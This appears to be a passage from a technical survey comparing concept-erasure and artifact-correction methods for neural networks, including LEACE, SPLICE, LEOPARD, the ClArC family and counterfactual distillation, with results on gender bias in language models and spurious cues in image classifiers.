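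LEACE changes activations so little because it subtracts a multiple of the best linear estimate of the concept. To erase the concept, it must subtract something that has the same covariance with the concept as the activation does. Among all linear quantities with that covariance, this multiple has the least variance.

Suppose half the images in the contrast example have the artifact. LEACE moves both $(n, n)$ and $(1+n, n)$ to $(n+0.5, n)$, which removes the artifact and keeps the contrast in both activations. The average squared change is 0.25. An ordinary orthogonal projection along $p$, with the overall mean as reference, replaces the first activation with a constant, and the average squared change is 1.25.

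### What the guarantee covers

After linear erasure, no linear predictor of the concept has a lower average loss than the best constant prediction. To see why, take any linear score $s = w\cdot a + b$. Both groups have the same mean activation, so $s$ has the same average $\bar s$ in both. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex, which means that the average loss is never lower than the loss at the average score:

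$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(s, t)\mid t] \;\ge\; \ell(\bar s, t).$$

Always answering $\bar s$ is therefore at least as good as using the activations.

The guarantee covers the loss but not accuracy. Suppose an activation takes the values −1, −1 and 2 for clean images and 1, 1 and −2 for images with the artifact. Both means are zero, so linear erasure has nothing to remove, and no weight on the activation would lower the loss of a logistic regression. But a threshold at zero still classifies two thirds of each group correctly.

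The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to compute the means and covariances. This matters a great deal when the concept is correlated with a class, as an artifact always is. In the two-feature example, the mean difference between images with and without the artifact is $(2, 1.6)$, because most images with the artifact belong to class 1. Erasing this direction leaves only $a_2 - 0.8a_1$, which is uncorrelated with the artifact in the training data only because the contributions of the class and the artifact cancel on average. The table gives the accuracy of a least-squares head refitted on the training data.

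| Correction | Artifact agrees with class | Artifact conflicts with class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 63.9% |
| Linear erasure of the artifact | 56.2% | 92.0% |
| Removal of the first activation only | 84.1% | 84.1% |

After linear erasure, the artifact counts against the class it used to favour, so the head does badly on the images it previously classified well. On a test set with equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting images, overall accuracy falls from 77.7% to 74.1%.

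A developer can find the right direction, $(2, 0)$, by comparing images with and without the artifact within one class, as Dreyer and colleagues did for the ClArC methods. Projecting out this direction completely removes the artifact's own effect on the activation. But a probe trained on the remaining activation would still identify the artifact's presence or absence correctly for 77% of the training images, because the class predicts it. When concept and class are correlated, a network can therefore fail a test of linear erasure after it has stopped using the artifact, or pass while still using it.

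### Preserving the covariance with the task

LEACE keeps the overall change small but does not account for the network's task. Holstege and colleagues measured the effect on Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled by profession and gender. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise professors, then erased gender from its last layer. In the most strongly correlated version of the data, 90% of the men were professors and 90% of the women were not. LEACE left 7% of the squared length of the covariance between the activations and the "professor" label. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which for a two-valued concept is the orthogonal projection that removes the direction between the two group means, left 0.1%.

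Their own method, SPLICE, adds a second condition to the first. If $y$ is the task label and $P$ the matrix of the projection, then

$$P\,\mathrm{cov}(a,t) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\mathrm{cov}(a,y) = \mathrm{cov}(a,y).$$

The projection has to be oblique, which means that it slides activations along the concept's direction onto a surface that contains the task's direction, instead of dropping them at a right angle. Among all maps that meet both conditions, SPLICE again makes the smallest average squared change. Its formula is

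$$P = W^{+}\,V(U^\top V)^{-1}U^\top\,W .$$

The columns of $U$ span all directions orthogonal to the whitened concept covariance. The columns of $V$ span the whitened task covariance and all directions orthogonal to both whitened covariances. The inverse exists only if the whitened covariances share no direction, because a map can't both delete and preserve the same direction. SPLICE and LEACE coincide when the whitened covariances are orthogonal.

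SPLICE can preserve this covariance and still lose information about the class. In the two-feature example, it keeps the covariance exactly as it was by scaling up $a_2 - 0.8a_1$ along with its noise. The total variance of the two activations rises from 4 to about 25, and the correlation between the best linear score and the class falls from 0.77 to 0.25. A similar effect appears when Holstege and colleagues apply SPLICE to the pixels of CelebA portraits, erasing "smiling" and preserving "glasses". The projection tends to darken the area around the eyes of people with glasses and lighten it for people without.

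LEACE, SAL and SPLICE all delete the same directions, and SPLICE can't restore the information this removes. An invertible linear map turns the output of one into the output of another, so any head for one has an exact equivalent for the others. This explains the theorem, already mentioned for the small classifier, that the choice among such projections makes no difference once a linear head is refitted without weight decay.

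The theorem requires a single minimum, which logistic regression without weight decay doesn't have if a linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, as is common in large layers. The experiments are consistent with the theorem where it applies. On the biographies, SPLICE had higher average and worst-group accuracy than LEACE and SAL when the correlation was strong and the head was refitted with weight decay, but the advantage disappeared as the weight decay approached zero.

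On the full set of 28 professions, where the link with gender is weaker, refitting the head made SAL, LEACE and SPLICE indistinguishable in accuracy (81.5% to 81.6%), even with weight decay. With the original head, SAL reduced accuracy from 81.3% to 78.4%, while LEACE and SPLICE reduced it only to 81.1%.

Erasing gender only slightly narrowed the gap in how often the network recognised men's and women's professions correctly. The gap was 14.2 points before erasure and between 12.1 and 13.3 points afterwards, with or without refitting. Some of the gap may come from real differences between the biographies, but linear erasure clearly doesn't make the network treat men and women equally.

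### Stereotypes and facts in language models

Refitting is usually impractical in a large language model, so the choice of projection matters more there. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models sentence openings such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession has a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which is high for "waiter" and low for "waitress". They wanted to erase the stereotype score while keeping the factual one.

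The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", with the stereotype score first and the factual score second. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Projection of the last layer | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 / 15.71 | 3.84 / 20.20 | 3.98 / 19.02 |
| SAL | 0.80 / 5.90 | 0.84 / 4.81 | 0.87 / 3.50 |
| LEACE | 0.85 / 12.14 | 0.88 / 16.32 | 0.88 / 7.68 |
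| SPLICE | 0.79 / 24.27 | 0.81 / 33.24 | 0.82 / 13.43 |

All three projections nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, and SPLICE kept the most factual information in every model. But SPLICE also changed how much the models used that information, raising the factual effect by more than half in both Llama 2 models and lowering it by 29% in Llama 3. When Holstege and colleagues applied SPLICE to the last nine layers of Llama 2 7B, the factual effect rose to 78.17, about five times its original value.

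After erasure, all nine stereotype values are below 1, so a male stereotype makes "he" slightly less likely, which is the direction the two-feature example would predict. Holstege and colleagues fitted the projections on 219 professions and tested them on other professions, chosen so that the two scores were uncorrelated. If the scores were correlated in the fitting data, the erased direction included some factual information, and the projection overcorrected.

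SPLICE worked less well when the task had many possible answers. In a test where the model had to identify which of two people a pronoun referred to, the task label was one of 40 professions. SPLICE improved accuracy more than the other projections in two of three models, but accuracy fell as Holstege and colleagues applied it to more layers.

### Reading an erased concept with a nonlinear classifier

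Linear erasure doesn't stop a head with a nonlinear layer from using the concept, and most heads in image networks have at least one such layer. For example, suppose clean images have an activation of 0 and images with the artifact have 2 or −2 equally often. The means are equal, so a linear classifier learns nothing, but a classifier that uses the absolute value of the activation identifies every artifact.

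Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, therefore try to match the whole distributions of the two groups. Their method, LEOPARD, learns a projection onto $r$ dimensions, $UU^\top$, by minimising

$$\gamma\,\lVert U^\top U - I\rVert_F^2 + \mathrm{MMD}^2 .$$

The first term keeps the columns of $U$ perpendicular and of length 1. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart the two groups are after projection. With $x, x'$ from one group, $y, y'$ from the other, and a similarity $k$ that falls smoothly with distance,

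$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

With the Gaussian similarity they use, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In practice the optimisation had trouble removing strong linear signals, so it worked better after a version of LEACE had removed them.

The number of dimensions kept, $r$, controls how much information the projection removes. On the biographies, using BERT that had not been fine-tuned to predict professions, a small neural network recovered gender from the original 768 dimensions with 99.4% accuracy. After projection to 150 dimensions, its accuracy was 55.9%, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. But accuracy at predicting occupation from the same activations fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions reduced gender accuracy slightly further, to 54.1%, but also reduced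 occupation accuracy to 54.1%.

Two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, reduced occupation accuracy even more than the 150-dimensional projection did, to 55.6% and 51.4%. They did better than LEOPARD on tweets, where the concept was whether the author wrote in African-American or Standard American English. Both lowered the accuracy of recovering the dialect from 88.0% to 53.7%, while sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.8% to 73.9%. With LEOPARD at 15 dimensions, the dialect could be recovered with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy was 70.2%. LEOPARD's projection is linear, and Saillenfest and Lemberger point out that it may have to discard many dimensions to remove a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly.

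Even a near-chance result from a nonlinear probe doesn't prove that the concept is gone. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiment with 50-dimensional representations of biographies, the probe detected almost no gender information after erasure, but the predicted occupations still differed between men and women. The differences in how often each occupation was predicted, summed over all occupations, fell from 0.57 to 0.29. At 0.29, someone who saw only the predicted occupation could guess the gender correctly 57% of the time if men and women were equally common.

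### Influence that has spread through an image network

Erasing a concept at one place in a network may also be too late if other activations already carry its influence. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied this with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on two datasets, Waterbirds and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object tend to match the type of car.

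For each image $x$, they made a copy $x'$ in which they had replaced the background or the object. They kept only pairs in which this lowered the score of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5. Both images then went through the network separately. At one layer, Wang and Lu copied the activations at the cue's location from the run on $x'$ into the run on $x$, and let the remaining layers finish. If $s$ is the score of the originally predicted class and $s_l$ the score after a swap at layer $l$, the share of the cue's effect that the swap undoes is

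$$\frac{s(x) - s_l}{s(x) - s(x')}.$$

A value near 1 means that replacing the activations at the cue's location works as well as removing the cue from the image. In early layers, the replacement mostly did work that well. Wang and Lu call a cue locked in once the value stays at or below 0.2 for three consecutive layers. Lock-in occurred in 86.2% to 93.1% of pairs, depending on the dataset and network, with a median onset between 57% and 66% of the way through the network.

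The paper's subtitle, that classifiers keep using cues "after they are removed", overstates the experiment's result. The original image still contained the cue, and the early layers had already processed it. The swap removed only what remained at the cue's location. For a background cue, the surviving influence must have moved into the bird's or car's positions, or into the transformer's class token, a separate vector that collects information from the whole image. Standard vision transformers base their prediction on the class token, which the swap never replaced, so the swap is bound to lose its effect by the last layer, but it need not lose it as early as halfway.

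Given the controls, slightly undersized masks are unlikely to have caused the result. Enlarging the masks delayed lock-in but didn't eliminate it. Mostly the same images locked in early under a different method of choosing replacement backgrounds (rank correlation 0.79 across 2,312 pairs).

These rates are more relevant to corrections that rely on a mask in a hidden layer. They don't carry over directly to LEACE or P-ClArC, which change a direction in the layer instead of the activations at certain positions, and so can also affect information that has moved elsewhere in the image. Wang and Lu also argue that a linear probe can miss a cue that still influences the prediction, because later activations may encode the cue nonlinearly or already have incorporated its effect.

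Wang and Lu trained a module to correct predictions without the edited image. It fills in the masked activations from their surroundings, at a layer chosen for each image. They measured the remaining influence as the corrected prediction's divergence from the prediction for $x'$, divided by the uncorrected prediction's divergence from it. This ratio averaged 0.15 when the module acted one layer before lock-in, 0.30 one layer after, and 0.41 three or more layers after. For small shifts, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the shift, so a ratio of 0.41 can mean that almost two thirds of the original shift remains.

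On Waterbirds, choosing the layer for each image gave a worst-group accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 91.4% for the best fixed layer and 75.8% without correction. On UrbanCars, the figures were 77.3%, 73.9% and 47.7%. These numbers need some caution because the paper is inconsistent. In its test of inaccurate masks, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is only 85.4% when the masks are correct. Its main results also list a remaining influence of about 0.9 for uncorrected networks, which should be 1 by definition.

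On UrbanCars, resetting only the background artifact reduced its remaining influence to 0.16, while the influence of the other artifact, a nearby object, rose slightly, to 1.05. Worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with this correction and 65.8% when the module reset only the object. Resetting the background first and the object at the same layer or a later one raised worst-group accuracy to 80.1%, but accuracy on images where both cues matched the car fell from 98.3% to 96.2%.

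## A 2026 replication with scarce data and few labels

Most of the experiments so far used plenty of images and reliable artifact labels. In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a replication under more difficult conditions. They re-implemented P-ClArC and RR-ClArC and compared them with three other methods on small datasets in which almost every image followed the correlation between artifact and class. They didn't test RRR or R-ClArC, and they left out A-ClArC because it differs from P-ClArC only in its reference point.

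### Eight exceptions to learn from

The replication used five collections of images, each with two classes:

- Squares are artificial pictures of a small square on a plain background. The class depends on the brightness of the square, and the artifact is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling is a set of CelebA portraits of people who are or aren't smiling. The artifact is the opacity of a watermark in the corner.
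- Blond contains CelebA portraits labelled by hair colour. The artifact is the person's gender.
- Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer metastases. The artifact is a colour cast, pink from one hospital and more purple from another.
- Follicles contains microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries. The class, primordial or growing, depends on the layers of cells, and the artifact is the follicle's size.

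Delzer and Bender made two versions of every dataset except the follicles, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of class A had one value of the artifact and 98% of class B had the other. The exceptions formed two minority groups, each with eight training and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, class A was split evenly between the two artifact values and class B was split 98% to 2%, which left one minority group of the same size. The follicle collection has only 1,507 images, so they used it unchanged. About four in five of its images follow the correlation.

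The symmetric version is harder for P-ClArC than the original ClArC tests, where the artifact occurred in only one class, so the head was trained on both classes at the clean level. In the symmetric version, almost all squares with a bright background belong to one class and almost all with a dark background to the other. A network that relies on the background would therefore assign every image to the same class after the projection, whatever the reference point. P-ClArC needs fine-tuning in this case and was fine-tuned for up to 25 epochs.

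Several of the artifacts are also continuous. Brightness and opacity can take any value from 0 to 1, and the labels divide them at 0.5, so backgrounds at 0.49 and 0.51 look the same but get different labels. These artifacts have no clean state, since every portrait has a watermark and every tissue image has some colour. The clean value for a colour cast is arbitrary, so Delzer and Bender tuned it as another setting. A projection can remove a continuous artifact only if the layer encodes it along a straight line.

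Eight images are also very few for estimating that line. Suppose a layer has 512 activations that vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of eight images will be a distance of about $\sqrt{512/8} = 8$ from the true mean. The artifact has to shift the activations by about 17 for the pattern direction to have a cosine of 0.9 with the true one. If both groups had 392 images, as the majority groups do, a shift of about 3 would be enough.

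### Three methods for comparison

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) sorts the training images into groups by class and artifact label and concentrates on the group with the highest loss. It minimises

$$\max_g\Big[\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{n\in g}\ell(f(x_n),y_n)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big],$$

where $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$, and the term with $C$ gives small groups extra priority. It updates every layer and uses strong weight decay to keep the network from memorising the small groups.

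Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on a subset with the same number of images from each group. It assumes the network has already learned the valid features but gives them too little weight.

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), which Bender co-wrote, first described counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). An image generator alters each image slightly until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher checks whether the true class has changed too. If the network now predicts "smiling" only because the watermark is bolder, the altered portrait is added to the training data with its original label, "not smiling". This supplies the exceptions the dataset lacks, without any artifact labels. Unlike the other four methods, CFKD can therefore be used even when the minority groups are empty.

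### Results with true artifact labels

The table gives the average group accuracy in percent, which is the mean of the accuracies for the four combinations of class and artifact value. A network that uses only the artifact gets 50%. All methods except CFKD had the true artifact labels.

| Dataset | No correction | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
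| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
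| Follicles | 72.5 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD was the most consistent method, with the highest accuracy on six datasets and the second highest on two. Its average gain was 19.4 points, compared with 14.3 for RR-ClArC, 10.6 for P-ClArC, 6.6 for Group DRO and 4.2 for DFR. The exception was the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, where CFKD left average accuracy unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find the cause. The altered tissue images looked plausible to them, but judging these properly takes a specialist.

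On most datasets, DFR's balanced subset contained only 32 images, and the network had usually memorised all of them already, so the loss was close to zero and DFR had little to learn from. On the follicles, the subset had 372 images, the network classified 81.6% of them correctly, and DFR gained 10.2 points. DFR's developers recommend using separate images that the network hasn't seen, but the replication reused training images so that every method had the same data.

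P-ClArC improved accuracy on all nine datasets and never collapsed as it had in several earlier studies. One likely reason is that fine-tuning came after the projection, so the head could adapt to it, whereas Dreyer and colleagues had fine-tuned before the projection. The choice of layer may have helped too. Dreyer and colleagues always used the last convolutional layer. On the squares, P-ClArC worked best directly after the first convolutional layer. On the blond portraits, it worked best at intermediate layers, and the deepest layers were among the worst.

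However, both corrections lowered accuracy in the majority groups on symmetric Camelyon17. P-ClArC averaged 72.1% across the groups and reached 62.6% in the worst one. Each of the two minority groups therefore scored at least 62.6%, so the two majority groups averaged at most 81.6%. The same calculation gives at most 93.9% for RR-ClArC. Before the correction, the network had classified every majority image in the validation set correctly. Part of this loss is intended, since some of the images were presumably classified correctly only because of their colour. On the squares, where the decision boundary can be plotted, neither method reduced accuracy in the majority groups.

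### Tuning on two images

RR-ClArC beat P-ClArC on eight of the nine datasets, by 0.1 to 14.9 points, and lost by 6.4 points on asymmetric Camelyon17. Its average lead is 3.7 points, with a standard error of about 2 points across the datasets. Much of the variation comes from how Delzer and Bender had to choose the settings.

For every method except CFKD, the replication used the version of each network with the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. When a minority group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average by 12.5 points. P-ClArC alone has 156 combinations of settings: 13 layers, two classes from which to estimate the direction, two kinds of direction and three ways of summarising the activations. Suppose a network classifies 30% of minority images correctly. In the symmetric version, it has a 0.8%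 chance of getting all four minority validation images right. Among 156 unrelated networks of this kind, about one would do so by luck.

RR-ClArC has even more settings, including penalty strengths from 0.1 to $10^7$, and small changes to them sometimes altered its accuracy drastically. Settings that worked well on one version of a dataset didn't work well on the other. Group DRO and DFR needed little tuning, which left fewer chances to pick a poor network that happened to do well on the validation set.

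The follicle dataset had more minority images for validation, but validation still didn't lead to the best P-ClArC network. The selected network used an SVM direction and reached 76.6% on the test set. With a pattern direction and the same settings otherwise, it would have reached 81.1%, more than RR-ClArC's 79.8%.

A second run on the squares indicates how large these effects are. It used inferred artifact labels, which differed from the true ones for only 3 of the 1,000 images in the symmetric version and 7 in the asymmetric one. Even so, RR-ClArC's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 86.8% on the symmetric version, and P-ClArC's fell from 85.2% to 76.2% on the asymmetric one. If so few changed labels can accompany shifts of 7 to 9 points, most of the differences between the two methods are too small to rely on, since only two of the nine are larger than 9 points.

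### Labels from clustered heatmaps

The inferred labels came from SpRAy, which groups images by their heatmaps. For each pair of heatmaps $h_i$ and $h_j$, taken from a chosen layer, it computes a similarity such as

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\big(-\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2\big).$$

The eigenvectors of the matrix $I - D^{-1}S$, where $S$ contains the similarities and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of their row sums, then give each image a few coordinates that place images with similar heatmaps close together. If some of the network's predictions rely on the artifact and others don't, the images should form separate clusters, and a person can label a whole cluster at once.

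Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, knowing which artifact they were looking for. Even so, they got no usable labels for four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond. Some clusters reflected other features, such as the background colour of the portraits or a black bar across some of the tissue images. These features may have been additional, unplanned artifacts.

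The table compares average group accuracy with true labels, given first, and with inferred labels.

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
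| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both lost a little over 3 points on average, but RR-ClArC's results varied much more. On the follicles, RR-ClArC scored below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. With inferred labels, it was better than P-ClArC only on the squares.

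About 96% of the inferred labels on the smiling portraits were correct, but SpRAy assigned 30 images to the minority group of people who weren't smiling, and only 6 of them belonged there. P-ClArC lost only 1.3 points despite these errors. If wrong labels are otherwise random, they shorten the difference between the two mean activations without changing its direction on average, and the shortening doesn't matter because $v$ has length 1.

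RR-ClArC lost 11.7 points on the same portraits, although it used the same kind of direction. The direction can't have been the main problem. Among the 20 networks with the highest validation accuracy, one did almost as well on the test set as the best network with true labels, but the wrongly labelled validation images led to a different choice.

### What CFKD had to work with

CFKD avoided these problems partly because it used information that the other methods lacked. Delzer and Bender generated four altered copies of each training and validation image, about 4,000 in all. A teacher network, trained on data without the correlation, judged the copies in place of a human expert, who would have to look at thousands of image pairs. Delzer and Bender also used the teacher's judgments to choose which version of the corrected network to keep. They based the choice on feedback accuracy, the share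 of altered images in which the true class had changed, so it didn't depend on two minority images.

In an earlier paper on the method, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) argue that the comparison puts CFKD at a disadvantage because the other methods receive perfect artifact labels. Those labels do help, but a teacher that already classifies minority images correctly is probably a bigger advantage. A developer who had such a network could simply use it as the classifier. The comparison is therefore most relevant to tasks where people can judge images reliably but have no unbiased data for training a network.

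Bender and colleagues tried a human teacher on squares with a weaker correlation, and the correction worked. A teacher that answered at random reduced the network's accuracy to chance, so the gain came from the teacher's knowledge, not just from having more images.

The image generator matters just as much. On symmetric Camelyon17, CFKD reached 78.7% with a generator that several of the same researchers developed. With three older generators, it reached 48.4% to 55.3%, no better than the uncorrected network.

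The 2026 study is also not an independent test of CFKD. Delzer and Bender both co-wrote the 2025 paper, which reports identical CFKD accuracies for the four symmetric datasets and the follicles, so these five results evidently come from the same runs. The replication is more independent for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, which other researchers developed. Bender and colleagues also found that RR-ClArC and DFR improved faster than CFKD as the number of images grew, though they still trailed it, so CFKD's large lead is partly due to the shortage of data.

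### Editing the weights of one layer

*Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (March 2026) also compares methods with scarce data. It tests A-ClArC and P-ClArC, with 20 cleaned images each, against a method that directly changes a layer's weights. This last method needs pairs of images that differ only in the artifact, but one pair can be enough.

Let $W$ be the layer's weight matrix, $k^*$ the layer's input for the image with the artifact, and $v^*$ its output for the clean copy. The edit changes $W$ so that $k^*$ produces $v^*$:

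$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top .$$

Here $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are the inputs that the layer receives from many images, and $\Lambda$ is a vector that the method fits. If the match has to be exact, then $\Lambda = (v^* - Wk^*)/(k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*)$, and the output for any other input $k$ changes by

$$\frac{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}\,(v^* - Wk^*).$$

The fraction is 1 for $k^*$ itself and close to 0 for inputs that have little in common with it. The factor $C^{-1}$ reduces the influence of features that are common in ordinary images, much as whitening does in LEACE.

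The method also chooses which layer to edit. It traces the difference between the network's outputs for the two images back to each layer, keeps the part that an edit could change, and picks the layer where this part is largest. It repeats the process until the two outputs are nearly equal or overall accuracy has dropped by a preset amount. On ResNet-18, it picked the most effective layer in 80% of the tests.

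For the main experiment, the researchers inserted a logo into half of the training images of one class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and into 60% of one class in ImageNet. They also used the skin lesions with coloured patches. The table gives accuracy first on images without the artifact, then on images with it. The weight edit used 20 clean images for the photographs and 10 for the lesions.

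| Correction | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 / 100.0 | 81.3 / 91.7 | 61.5 / 87.5 |
| A-ClArC | 76.8 / 79.3 | 75.7 / 82.3 | 54.5 / 59.5 |
| Weight edit | 94.3 / 94.4 | 81.3 / 83.3 | 61.0 / 62.5 |

A-ClArC made the networks less dependent on the artifact but lowered accuracy on images both with and without it. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gap between the two shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, but accuracy on clean images fell by 17.7 points. P-ClArC lowered accuracy far more in the same test. The weight edit nearly eliminated the gap with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. Even with a single pair of images, it reduced the gap to 1.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.2 on ImageNet.

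For the photographs, both test sets contain only images of the class that carried the logo in training, so a small gap doesn't show that the logo has stopped causing networks to assign images of other classes to this one. The paper's backdoor experiment tests this with networks that had learned from false labels to assign any image with the logo to one class. On CIFAR-10, the share of such images assigned to the wrong class fell from 99.9% to 6.3% with A-ClArC and to 0.3% with the weight edit. Overall accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.5% with A-ClArC and to 93.6% with the weight edit.

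Twenty images are very few for estimating a concept direction, so we can conclude little from the experiment about how A-ClArC performs with more data. The comparison did not include RR-ClArC. Clean copies are easy to obtain when researchers have inserted the logo themselves, but for the skin lesions they had to cover each patch by hand with skin from elsewhere in the photograph.

On Waterbirds, the weight edit raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 69.2%, while Group DRO reached only 63.6%. Earlier studies had found large gains from Group DRO on this dataset, so its result here may reflect poor tuning more than a weakness of the method.
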